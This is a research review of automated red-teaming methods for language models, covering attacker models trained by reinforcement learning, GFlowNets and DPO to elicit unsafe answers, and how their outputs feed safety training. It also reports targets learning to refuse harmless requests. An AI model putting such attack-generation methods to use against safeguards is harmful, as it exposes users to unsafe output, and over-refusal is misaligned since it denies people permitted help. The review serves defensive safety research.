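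All of these methods depend on someone choosing the axes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels cells by attack strategy and encoding, so that defenders can sort failures into groups they understand. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by text similarity instead of using a grid. This could find regions that nobody thought to list, but it gives up the readable labels. *T-MAP* (2026), which uses an archive to attack AI agents, measures prompt diversity separately, on the grounds that archive coverage does not establish how diverse the prompts are.

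There is a further property that a grid ignores, which is whether a real person would ever write the prompt. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure this alongside success and variety. They start from 14 written safety policies, and have an attacker model, Gemma 3 27B, write 20,000 prompts for each. A prompt succeeds only if all five sampled responses from Llama 3.1 8B are unsafe. A policy counts as covered when more than 10% of its prompts succeed. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts. *Fidelity* compares how predictable the prompts are to a small language model trained on real user messages,

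$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}}{\text{PPL}_p},$$

where $P$ is the number of policies, $\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a model) of real messages, and $\text{PPL}_p$ is that of the generated prompts for policy $p$. A higher value means more natural prompts.

Hu and colleagues then trained the attacker with DPO, using successful prompts as the chosen examples and unsuccessful prompts as the rejected ones. They could steer the attacker toward different behavior by changing which pairs they trained it on.

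| Training of the attacker | Policies covered (of 14) | ASR | Distinct topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Successful prompts | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Successful prompts, near-copies removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Successful prompts, plus pairs favouring natural wording | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

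Training the attacker for success alone more than doubled the ASR, but the prompts became less varied and less natural. Removing near-copies almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the ASR by less than four points, which seems worthwhile. Making the wording more natural lowered the ASR by more and also reduced variety somewhat. With both changes, the trained attacker still did better than the untrained one on every measure. Steering the untrained attacker also involved trade-offs. When the researchers steered its wording towards that of real users, fidelity rose from 0.475 to as much as 0.498, but the ASR fell from 21.1% to 12.6%. When they told it not to repeat the topic of an earlier successful prompt, the number of topics rose from 196 to 225, but the ASR fell to 16.3%.

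Hu and colleagues recommend putting coverage first when looking for new risks, diversity first when producing training data, and fidelity first when estimating how often real users will get unsafe answers. The advice about training data is sensible, but they did not test it by comparing a target model trained on varied attacks with one trained on repetitive ones.

They put the target through two rounds of safety training on the successful attacks, and retrained the attacker against the new target each time. The ASR fell only modestly, from 48.4% to 42.1% and then to 39.4%. The successful attacks still covered nearly as many distinct topics, going from 321 to 302 and then to 306.

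## Steering generation by the model's remaining failures: Active Attacks

Archive search needs someone to list the harms and attack styles before it starts, but *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) does not use a list. The method trains an attacker model until it finds prompts that work, trains the target model to refuse those prompts, and then trains a new attacker against the updated target. The new attacker has to find prompts that the target has not already learned to refuse. The method also counters the tendency of trained attackers to repeat one successful prompt.

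### Why an attacker rewarded for success repeats itself

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a prompt $x$, the target model answers, and a safety classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. The average of this probability over the target's possible answers is the reward $r(x)$. Training looks for the attacker $p_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

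Nothing in the first term favours variety. An attacker that always writes one prompt with a reward of 0.95 does better than one that writes a thousand different prompts with a reward of 0.94. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the attacker has moved from the language model it started as, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Its main purpose is to keep the prompts readable, but it also limits repetition, because the attacker that maximises the whole expression writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

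$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the starting model and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yun and colleagues used, the ideal attacker writes the first about 20 times as often as the second. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises that ratio to about ten trillion.

In practice, attackers often collapse without reaching this ideal mixture. Standard algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO learn from prompts that the attacker has just written. When a prompt works, they make it more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. They don't reinforce effective prompts that the attacker never writes.

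In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker with REINFORCE against Google's Gemma 2B, and 98.5% of its prompts worked on that model. The prompts were almost identical, and on nine of ten other models, none of them worked. PPO with an added reward for novelty, a common remedy, found no prompts that worked on Gemma 2B. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) likewise describes earlier adaptive attackers as finding only a narrow range of successful attacks.

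### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues turned to *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, which researchers also use to propose molecules, where many good candidates are more useful than one. A GFlowNet learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. In the form that Yun and colleagues use, the reward and the training loss are

$$R(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = \big(\log p_\theta(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2.$$

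$Z$ is a learned number that estimates the sum of $R$ over all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $p_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the same ideal mixture as before, but training reaches it differently. When the attacker writes a prompt more often than its reward justifies, the expression in brackets is positive and training lowers that prompt's probability, even if the prompt works every time. The loss also applies to any prompt, regardless of its source or age, so the attacker can keep learning from a buffer of prompts found earlier.

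A GFlowNet alone did poorly against models with safety training, where successes are rare. Only 11.6% of its prompts worked on Gemma 2B. Lee and colleagues then trained the starting attacker to imitate all the good prompts found during GFlowNet training, weighting them equally. This took under 5% of the total training time and raised the success rate to 85.2%. The prompts also worked between 23% and 77% of the time on the ten other models.

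Even so, the variety was partly superficial. Yun and colleagues found that nearly all of a GFlowNet attacker's prompts for one target were requests for ways to find out where someone lives, worded differently enough to look varied in an embedding space. They proposed another measure, *categorical distance*, which is 1 if Llama Guard 2 puts two prompts in different harm categories and 0 if it puts them in the same one. The average is the share of pairs that fall in different categories.

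### Closing off one region at a time

Active Attacks keeps the GFlowNet and changes the target underneath it:

1. The attacker trains against the target for 1,000 steps. Every prompt that scores above a threshold goes into a permanent collection.
2. The target writes a refusal to each collected prompt, after an instruction to refuse, and then trains on these pairs with SFT.
3. The attacker returns to its starting weights, and its buffer of old finds is emptied.
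4. The search begins again on the repaired target, for five rounds of search in all.
5. At the end, the starting attacker learns to imitate successful prompts from every round. It writes the prompts for training the final model.

The search moves because repairing the target lowers the reward for prompts that used to work. Suppose a kind of prompt drew harmful answers with probability 0.9 before the repair and 0.05 after it. With $\beta = 0.1$, its reward $R$ falls by a factor of $e^{8.5}$, or about 5,000. The attacker is still trained to match the reward, so nearly all the probability that used to go to those prompts moves to others that still work. Resetting the attacker keeps it from starting the new round stuck on prompts that have stopped working. Step 5 guards against the target being shaped mostly by the last round, which might happen if it is repaired in sequence.

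Nobody has to define the boundaries between regions, because they depend on how the target generalises. If learning to refuse to locate one person makes the target refuse to locate anyone, all attacks on that subject stop earning a reward. If it learns to refuse only one phrasing, other phrasings still earn a reward and the next attacker can find them.

This has two drawbacks. The attacker gets no reward from a target that has learned what is harmful or from one that refuses too broadly, so the loop can't distinguish between them. And $R$ includes $p_{\text{ref}}$, so the search favours prompts that the starting attacker was already likely to write. A small model trained mostly on English requests is unlikely to generate self-harm prompts in Hausa, however badly the target handles them.

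### Defence rates on four models

Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the attacker and tested four targets: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. They compared six ways of producing prompts. Two use no feedback from the target. The attacker either sees five harmful examples and writes another, or trains on existing harmful prompts with SFT before generating prompts. The other four are REINFORCE, PPO with a novelty reward, GFlowNet, and GFlowNet with Active Attacks.

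Each method supplied 1,024 prompts, the target model generated the refusals in the same way for every method, and the reinforcement-learning methods had equal numbers of queries. The researchers attacked each trained model with prompts from all six methods and repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds. The *defence rate* is the share of prompts that the model withstands, or 100% minus the ASR.

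| Source of training prompts | All six attack sets | The four attackers trained by reinforcement learning | Active Attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Five examples | 52.3% | 28.9% | 17.3% |
| SFT | 55.8% | 34.0% | 23.3% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 72.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 82.9% | 74.7% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

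The first column of figures is the study's headline average, which makes the untreated models look safer than they are because two of the six attack sets hardly work. Untreated models already withstand about 98% of the prompts from those two sets, which come from the methods without feedback, but only about 10% of the prompts from the other four.

The SFT row is the most useful comparison for judging the value of targeting because it uses essentially the same attacker before any feedback from the target, with the same number of prompts and the same way of writing refusals. On the four attack sets that work, steering raised the defence rate from 34.0% to 99.7%. But all four sets come from attackers trained against these same targets, so the test favours training data made in that way.

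The scoring is also somewhat lenient. Llama Guard 2 rates five answers to each prompt, and the model passes if the average probability of harm is below 0.5. A model that gives a plainly harmful answer in two of the five tries would usually still pass.

### What the 440-fold ratio measures

The abstract reports that Active Attacks improved "cross-attack success rates against GFlowNets" from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. The two figures measure different attacks on differently trained models. When Yun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on GFlowNet prompts, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts still succeeded. When they trained it on Active Attacks prompts instead, 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded.

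The ratio depends almost entirely on the smaller number. Over three runs of 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is about two successes. With one more success the ratio would be about 320, and with one fewer it would be about 960. On Llama, where no GFlowNet prompt got through, it can't be calculated at all. The rates themselves are more informative:

| Target | Active Attacks against GFlowNet training | GFlowNet against Active Attacks training |
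|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

The gap is large on every model, though the first column of rates varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points for Qwen. Near-zero rates in the second column are to be expected, because Active Attacks is a GFlowNet search on the original target until the first repair, so its training data should already include many of the prompts that a GFlowNet finds. The first column is the stronger evidence, since it shows that an ordinary GFlowNet missed a lot.

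### How far the tests stray from the training data

All six attack sets come from the same small attacker model, which writes direct requests of 5 to 20 tokens. Prompts that short can't contain a long role play, a conversation over several turns or a passage of code that hides the request. The study also adds no outside benchmark of harmful prompts, so the test lacks a held-out attack family in any strong sense. It also doesn't include an adaptive attack on the finished model, the kind of test that exposed the limits of Rainbow Teaming's near-perfect result.

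In a second experiment, Yun and colleagues tested whether the training data carry over to other models. They trained nine other models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the prompts found against Qwen2.5 1.5B. After training on Active Attacks prompts, these models withstood 97.5% to 99.4% of attacks.

The other steered methods did much worse here. On Qwen2.5 14B, GFlowNet prompts gave a defence rate of 61.9%, compared with 76.4% for prompts written from five examples. REINFORCE and GFlowNet also did worse than the five-example prompts on the 7B and 32B versions. The standard deviations are mostly around 10 points or more, so steering may not have made the data worse, but it brought no clear benefit on these models. A narrow set of attacks probably fits the model that produced it too closely. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a related pattern in self-play at a much larger scale, where attacks found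 against one defender did not always work on others.

### One classifier as both reward and judge

Llama Guard 2 provides the attacker's reward, filters the prompts for the training set, and evaluates the finished model. Any consistent error it makes will therefore affect all three stages without showing up in the results.

Some of the published examples are harmless prompts mistakenly counted as successful attacks. One of those for Qwen is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which Llama Guard 2 classifies as specialised advice. The examples for Llama include a request for a plan to keep other users off your own network, and those for Gemma include a request to research Spain's laws against attacking people. The loop pairs prompts like these with refusals, so it trains the target not to answer them. Such errors may also become more common with each round, because as the target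 learns to refuse obviously harmful requests, the classifier's false alarms become one of the few remaining sources of reward.

Yun and colleagues repeated the search with a different classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and Active Attacks again had a higher success rate than a plain GFlowNet, 87.4% against 82.0%. This shows that the search works with another reward, but not that a second classifier would give the same results as the first. The figure also needs checking, because the study reports the same mean and standard deviation for a separate experiment on attacker models. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026), a smaller replication of GFlowNet red-teaming, found that the choice of classifier affected both the success and the variety of attacks. In English, training with Llama Guard 3 produced less successful but more varied attacks than training with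 Qwen3Guard, and the reverse was true in Turkish.

The Qwen model kept its general ability after Active Attacks training, with scores on six standard tests ranging from 0.6 points lower to 3.2 points higher. But these tests cover school mathematics, exam questions and common-sense reasoning, so a model could refuse every question about medicines or locks and score just as well. Yun and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, and their final training set contains only refusals, including refusals of some harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues saw wrongful refusals rise sharply after training on disguised attacks alone. The prompts in Active Attacks are plainer, so the increase might be smaller, but the 99.7% defence rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests.

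### Stable-GFlowNet finds variety on a fixed target

Changing the target is one way to broaden the search. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, left the target alone and repaired the GFlowNet instead. They traced much of its repetition to $Z$, which is hard to estimate over an enormous space of possible prompts. Their loss compares two prompts at a time, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2$$

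If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever the value of $Z$. The method ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards because the target's answers vary between tries, so small differences may be noise.

Kwon and colleagues also removed $p_{\text{ref}}$ from the reward and instead used a filter that rejects a prompt only if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. Without a constraint of this kind, the attacker starts producing gibberish, which classifiers often give a middling harm score. The filter allows unusual prompts as long as they are readable.

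*Unique attacks* are groups of similar successful prompts. With the ordinary loss, replacing $p_{\text{ref}}$ with the filter raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and also ignoring near-ties raised it to 121. The filter made the largest difference, which supports the concern that $p_{\text{ref}}$ confines an attacker to familiar prompts. In the main comparison, on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Stable-GFlowNet found 134 unique attacks among 1,024 prompts, the ordinary GFlowNet about 18, and PPO 3. All three had success rates above 90%.

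The researchers then trained the target on each method's successful attacks and tested it against the others. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Untreated | After GFlowNet training | After Stable-GFlowNet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.75% | 4.69% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 22.53% | 0.75% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 2.96% | 0.55% |

The two training sets are similar in size and share the same attacker model, classifier and refusal style. They differ mainly in variety, so this is a cleaner test of variety than most. The pattern resembles the Active Attacks result, even though the target never changed during the search. A lopsided cross-attack score therefore does not prove that repairing the target was necessary. Kwon and colleagues cite Active Attacks but did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear which approach finds more.

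Jailbreak-R1 is the best test on unfamiliar attacks. It is an 8-billion-parameter attacker that others trained on different targets, and it writes long prompts that set up a scenario. More varied training data helped against it, but the difference between 2.96% and 0.55% is only about 25 prompts in 1,024.

The same study's results for training on the other methods' attacks are less reliable. Where a method had few successes, Kwon and colleagues copied them until they had about 900 examples, so the training data from Jailbreak-R1 contained only roughly 75 distinct prompts. For Rainbow Teaming, they report a 66% success rate in the main results but elsewhere count only 38 successes in 1,024 prompts, which is under 4%.

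Kwon and colleagues did use a second judge. When they replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma, Stable-GFlowNet's attack success rate hardly changed, at 93.6%. So its successes are not just errors specific to one classifier, though two classifiers can make the same mistakes. The only side effect the study reports is a drop in MMLU accuracy from 60.4% to 60.2%, which is little evidence about over-refusal.

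### Steered and unsteered prompts on public tests: ReverseGen

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReverseGen, an earlier method that allows a comparison on tests that no attacker in the study wrote. A *proposer* model first learns to write prompts resembling a small seed set. It then trains with DPO on its own successful and unsuccessful prompts, much as Hu and colleagues' attacker does. The cycle repeats three times against an unchanged target. With Llama 2 7B as proposer and Vicuna 7B as target, the success rate rose from 5.4% before steering to 22.6%, 76.8% and 87.8% over the three rounds. Against the better-guarded Llama 2-chat 7B, it reached only 8.5%.

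Li and colleagues trained Vicuna on prompts from each proposer, both before and after it had learned from the target's failures. The table gives the resulting attack success rates:

| Training prompts | HH-RLHF | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 3.5% | 24% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, unsteered | 1.4% | 1.2% | 4% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, steered | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, unsteered | 2.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
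| Llama 2 7B, steered | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

Steering helped on the two unfamiliar tests, but it prevented only two to six more failures on each of AdvBench (520 prompts) and MaliciousInstruct (100 prompts). On HH-RLHF, the source of the seed prompts, it helped with one proposer and hurt with the other. Averaged over the three tests, unsteered prompts achieved about 85% of the total reduction.

This advantage is much smaller than in Active Attacks, where unsteered prompts left the model open to most of the trained attackers. The models and methods differ, but the tests probably explain much of the gap. Public benchmarks contain direct requests that almost any refusal training covers, while a trained attacker searches for whatever that training missed. Steering might therefore help a lot against persistent automated attacks but little against ordinary misuse.

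### Repairing the target with preference pairs: Self-MOA

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, also let the target change during the search, but trained it for helpfulness as well as safety. They applied their system, Self-MOA, to four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers.

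In each of 15 rounds, one helper model expands a sample of seed prompts and another disguises their intent. The target model answers each prompt several times, and separate classifiers score the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew an answer both harmful and helpful return to the seed pool and are used to train the two helper models. Contrasting answers become preference pairs. After about every 1,000 pairs, the target model trains on them with a two-objective version of DPO that weights safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01.

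Saha and colleagues compared Self-MOA with the same training algorithm run on about 70,000 human-labelled examples from the PKU data. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data, and its average safety score was 17.1% better on a set of attack datasets and 12.3% better on the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark. These scores came from evaluators that were not used in training, which removes the main weakness of the Active Attacks test. Human raters also preferred Self-MOA, by 7.9% on safety and 2.7% on helpfulness.

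The comparison can't show how much of the gains came from following the target's failures. Self-MOA's answers come from the target, while the PKU answers come from elsewhere and include many unsafe answers labeled "chosen". A run with the same loop but randomly selected prompts would have separated these effects. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may also be smaller for a model that starts with its safety training intact.

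Self-MOA did measure helpfulness on harmless prompts. The average fell by 4.1% from the stripped model, slightly less than the 4.8% drop after training on the PKU data. That average covers ordinary instructions and safe questions about physical safety, but not the harmless questions in XSTest.

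## Building the response pairs: varied rejected answers against random samples

Most of the methods described so far change which prompts go into training. A developer can also keep the prompts fixed and improve the two responses in each preference pair. The rejected response is often harder to get, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests will usually keep refusing when asked several times, leaving nothing unsafe to mark as rejected.

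### Models too safe to supply a rejected answer

In *BPO*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024) wanted several response pairs for each of about 5,000 SafeRLHF prompts, so they sampled answers from a lightly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 score them. The answers were mostly safe and very similar. Pairs built from them gave a win rate of 31.18% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 45.75% for the dataset's original pairs. When they used jailbreak prompts for half of the answers, so that they could pair risky responses with safe ones, the win rate rose to 46.18%.

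When two responses are equally safe, which one gets labeled "chosen" has little to do with safety, but DPO still trains on the difference between them. That probably explains why ordinary sampling did poorly. But BPO's tests measured only the quality of ordinary conversation, so they don't show how the elicited answers affected robustness.

In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) build each pair from one model's answers to the same prompt. The chosen response is the model's ordinary refusal, and the rejected response is a harmful answer elicited by attacking the model. A safety classifier checks both, and the pair stays in the dataset only if the refusal is rated safe and the other answer unsafe. This filter removes mislabelled pairs, which Kumar and colleagues found in large numbers in public datasets.

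The recipe trains with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and averages each response's log-probability over its length. The averaging helps because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. Chae and colleagues took 2,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF and compared several ways of eliciting the rejected answers. The table gives the average share of harmful responses over four tests, three from outside HH-RLHF.

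| How the rejected answers were elicited | Alpaca | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Jailbreak templates | 31.4% | 18.7% |
| Combining an aligned and an unaligned model | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Suppressing refusal inside the model | 12.2% | – |
| The new attack | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Three of these averages are half a point higher than the printed ones, which don't match the individual test scores.

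The choice of rejected answers matters, since training with those from one source made Mistral more harmful. Chae and colleagues describe these answers as often truncated or ungrammatical, so Mistral may have learned to avoid broken text instead of harmful text. However, the same kind of data worked well on Alpaca.

The experiment has no group trained on unsafe answers from ordinary sampling. Such a group would have been easy to include, because both models already gave harmful responses to more than a third of the test prompts. Chae and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 because they considered them too safe to show much improvement, yet those are the models that need an attack to produce rejected answers. Accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by at most 0.2 points. Every chosen response was a refusal, and the study did not test whether the models began refusing harmless requests.

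### Searching for rare unsafe answers

Another way to find a rejected answer is to keep the prompt as it is and sample many responses. If each response is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of finding at least one unsafe answer in $N$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each sampled answer has a $p = 0.5\%$ chance of being unsafe, 16 samples include at least one unsafe answer 7.7% of the time, 64 samples 27% of the time, and 1,024 samples 99.4% of the time. Failures this rare still matter because, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out, they will occur when people query a model billions of times a day.

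$p$ varies widely between prompts. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) sampled answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They found an unsafe answer for 9% of the requests with 16 samples per request, 18% with 64 and 73% with 1,024. If $p$ were the same for every request, 9% with 16 samples would imply 31% with 64 and almost 100% with 1,024. A modest number of random samples therefore yields rejected answers mainly for the prompts on which the model fails most easily.

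Hajra and colleagues designed Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS) to reach more of the rare failures without writing out a thousand full answers. To produce 64 answers, it works as follows:

1. The model writes the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers to the same prompt.
2. The program keeps 256 of these openings, chosen for quality and variety.
3. The model extends each by another 64 tokens, and the program keeps 64 of them.
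4. The model extends the survivors by up to 384 tokens.

At each pruning step, the program looks for the subset $A$ of $n$ partial answers with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in A} q(s) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(s_i, s_j).$$

Here $q(s)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of $s$, which helps to exclude gibberish. The distance $d$ compares the model's internal representations of two answers. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the program adds one answer at a time, which guarantees at least half of the best possible score. With $\lambda = 64$, variety dominates the score, because a difference of 0.016 in average distance outweighs the whole range of $q$, from 0 to 1.

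The method relies on refusals resembling one another. When Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 answers to a single prompt by meaning, the unsafe ones usually formed clusters away from the refusals. A subset chosen for variety includes only a few near-identical refusals, which leaves more room for other answers. The pruning doesn't use a harm classifier, so it can keep kinds of unsafe answer that a classifier would miss.

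Across four models and four sets of 100 harmful requests, PDPS found at least one unsafe answer for 96% of the requests on average. Sixty-four independent random samples did so for 70%, and 1,024 random samples for about 97%. The comparison with 64 samples somewhat favors PDPS, because PDPS also uses computation on openings it discards. It generates up to about 106,000 tokens per prompt, enough for 208 full-length random answers. The difference in measured running time was smaller, with PDPS taking about twice as long as 64 random samples on Llama 2 13B.

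On some models, neither method finds many unsafe answers. On Qwen3 32B, PDPS found unsafe answers to 43% of the AdvBench requests and random sampling to 15%. Even 1,024 random samples raised that to only 56%. When the researchers added a short phrase that pushes the model towards compliance, PDPS rose to 100% and random sampling to 99%. Careful selection of answers helps most when unsafe answers are rare, and a change to the prompt can make them common enough for random sampling to work about as well.

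### Training on the varied answers

Finding more failures doesn't guarantee better training data, so Hajra and colleagues also tested how well each method's answers worked for training. They generated 64 answers per prompt with each method, kept the unsafe ones as negative examples, and used the model's own refusals as positive examples. They trained the model on these with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then drew 64 random answers to each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any answer was unsafe.

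| Source of the unsafe answers | ASR after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Independent random samples | 36% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| PDPS | 24% |

This is one of the few tests that directly compare steered and random data, and PDPS did best. Random samples still gave an improvement of 39 points, about three quarters of PDPS's 51.

The abstract reports "33% and 41% greater reductions in ASR" for PDPS than for random sampling and diverse beam search. Those percentages compare the rates that remained after training. PDPS left an ASR of 24%, which is 33% lower than the 36% left by random sampling and 41% lower than the 41% left by diverse beam search. ASR fell by 51 percentage points with PDPS, 39 with random sampling and 34 with diverse beam search, so the reduction with PDPS was 31% greater than with random sampling and 50% greater than with diverse beam search.

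Diverse beam search did worse than random sampling. It builds several answers in parallel and penalises them for using the same tokens, which changes wording more than meaning. On Qwen2.5 7B, its unsafe answers were less varied than random ones. On Llama 2 7B, only about 22 of its 64 answers contained any text, and a stronger diversity penalty cut that to about 11. The result doesn't count against variety itself, because the method can produce less of it than random sampling does.

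It is harder to tell whether variety explains PDPS's advantage, because the three training sets probably differed in size. Each method produced 64 answers per prompt, but the study doesn't report how many were unsafe. In the main experiments, PDPS found unsafe answers for more prompts than random sampling did, and it nearly always found more of them per successful prompt. A model trained on its output may simply have seen more examples. A fair test would train each model on the same number of unsafe answers, spread over the same prompts.

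Hajra and colleagues also don't name the model they trained. Its starting ASR of 75% matches two combinations of model and dataset in their main experiments. One is Qwen2.5 7B on AdvBench, where diverse beam search found unsafe answers for 88 of 100 prompts and random sampling for 75. If they used this combination, diverse beam search covered more prompts but still produced a less safe model, which would favour variety as the explanation. The other is Llama 2 13B on MaliciousInstruct, where diverse beam search succeeded on only 37 prompts. In that case, it may have produced a less safe model because it supplied so little training data.

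*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) provides some independent support for variety. It trains a model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations in ways that would otherwise produce harmful answers. A small but varied set of disturbances kept the benefit of the complete set, whereas using one disturbance per round left the model considerably more vulnerable. The training method is quite different, but the comparison separates the effect of variety from the effect of number, which the PDPS experiment does not.

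The 12-point gap between PDPS and random sampling comes from one result per method, with no reported spread between training runs. The ASR is also sensitive to small error rates in the classifier that judges the answers. If it wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless answers, a set of 64 harmless answers will count as a successful attack 23% of the time. Some of the remaining 24% may therefore be classifier error, which would make all three trained models safer than they look. And since Hajra and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, the model with the lowest ASR could also be the one that refuses too much.

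### Borrowed answers and the model's own

A developer also has to decide where the chosen response comes from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that taking it from a stronger model can go badly wrong, even though that model's refusals are likely to be clearer and better written. They built several sets of pairs from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, changing only the responses. They then trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set with DPO and tested them on 100 AdvBench requests.

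| Chosen response | Rejected response | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B | Average ASR, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | Model's own | 64% | 56.5% |
| From a larger open model | Model's own | 50% | 54.8% |
| From GPT-4o | Model's own | 56% | 53.8% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 26% | 28.3% |
| From the dataset | From the dataset | 27% | 25.7% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 30% | 22.2% |
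| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 14.3% |

The model's own answers gave the lowest ASR on all six models. The abstract describes stronger models as an especially poor source, but the dataset's answers did about as badly in the same role, so the strength of the other model isn't the cause. In two rows with the same chosen responses, the average ASR was 25.7% when the rejected responses came from the dataset and 56.5% when they came from the model itself. ASR seems to rise when the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources.

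Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that the answers in such pairs are too easy to tell apart. A simple linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. The DPO loss on these pairs fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps, after which the model had little more to learn from them. The model could have achieved this low loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning anything about harm. When both answers came from the model itself, they overlapped more and the loss fell slowly.

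Across all the datasets, the safest models were trained on pairs that were neither very easy nor very hard to separate. Pairs that are too similar carry only a weak signal about safety, which fits the poor results from ordinary sampling in *BPO*.

The researchers tried to identify the cue that revealed which response in each pair was the chosen one. The ASR was 51% with the dataset's chosen answers. It was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they matched the responses for relevance. With only 100 test requests, none of these changes is clearly more than chance, so the cue remains unknown.

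However, ease of separation can't be the whole explanation, because Chae and colleagues improved both of their models with pairs of a short refusal and a detailed harmful answer, which are also easy to tell apart. An obvious difference does no harm if it is a difference in safety, but it becomes a problem when the model can satisfy the training objective by copying someone's style.

In the three worst rows, nobody checked that the model's own answer was less safe than the borrowed one, which may be another, simpler cause of the poor results. All six models had already gone through SFT on 50,000 SafeRLHF examples, so some of their answers were probably refusals. Marking a refusal as rejected trains the model to refuse less. The dataset's chosen answers are another risk, since Kumar and colleagues judged most of those in the SafeRLHF data unsafe. The full results have no figures for the models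 before DPO, so it's unclear whether the borrowed answers reduced safety or only failed to improve it.

The fairest estimate of the benefit of using a model's own answers comes from the rows where a reward model picked both the best and the worst response. In those rows, the average ASR was 14.3% with the model's own answers and 22.2% with answers from eleven models. This 7.9-point advantage is far smaller than the 40-point gap between using the model's own answers and using GPT-4o's.

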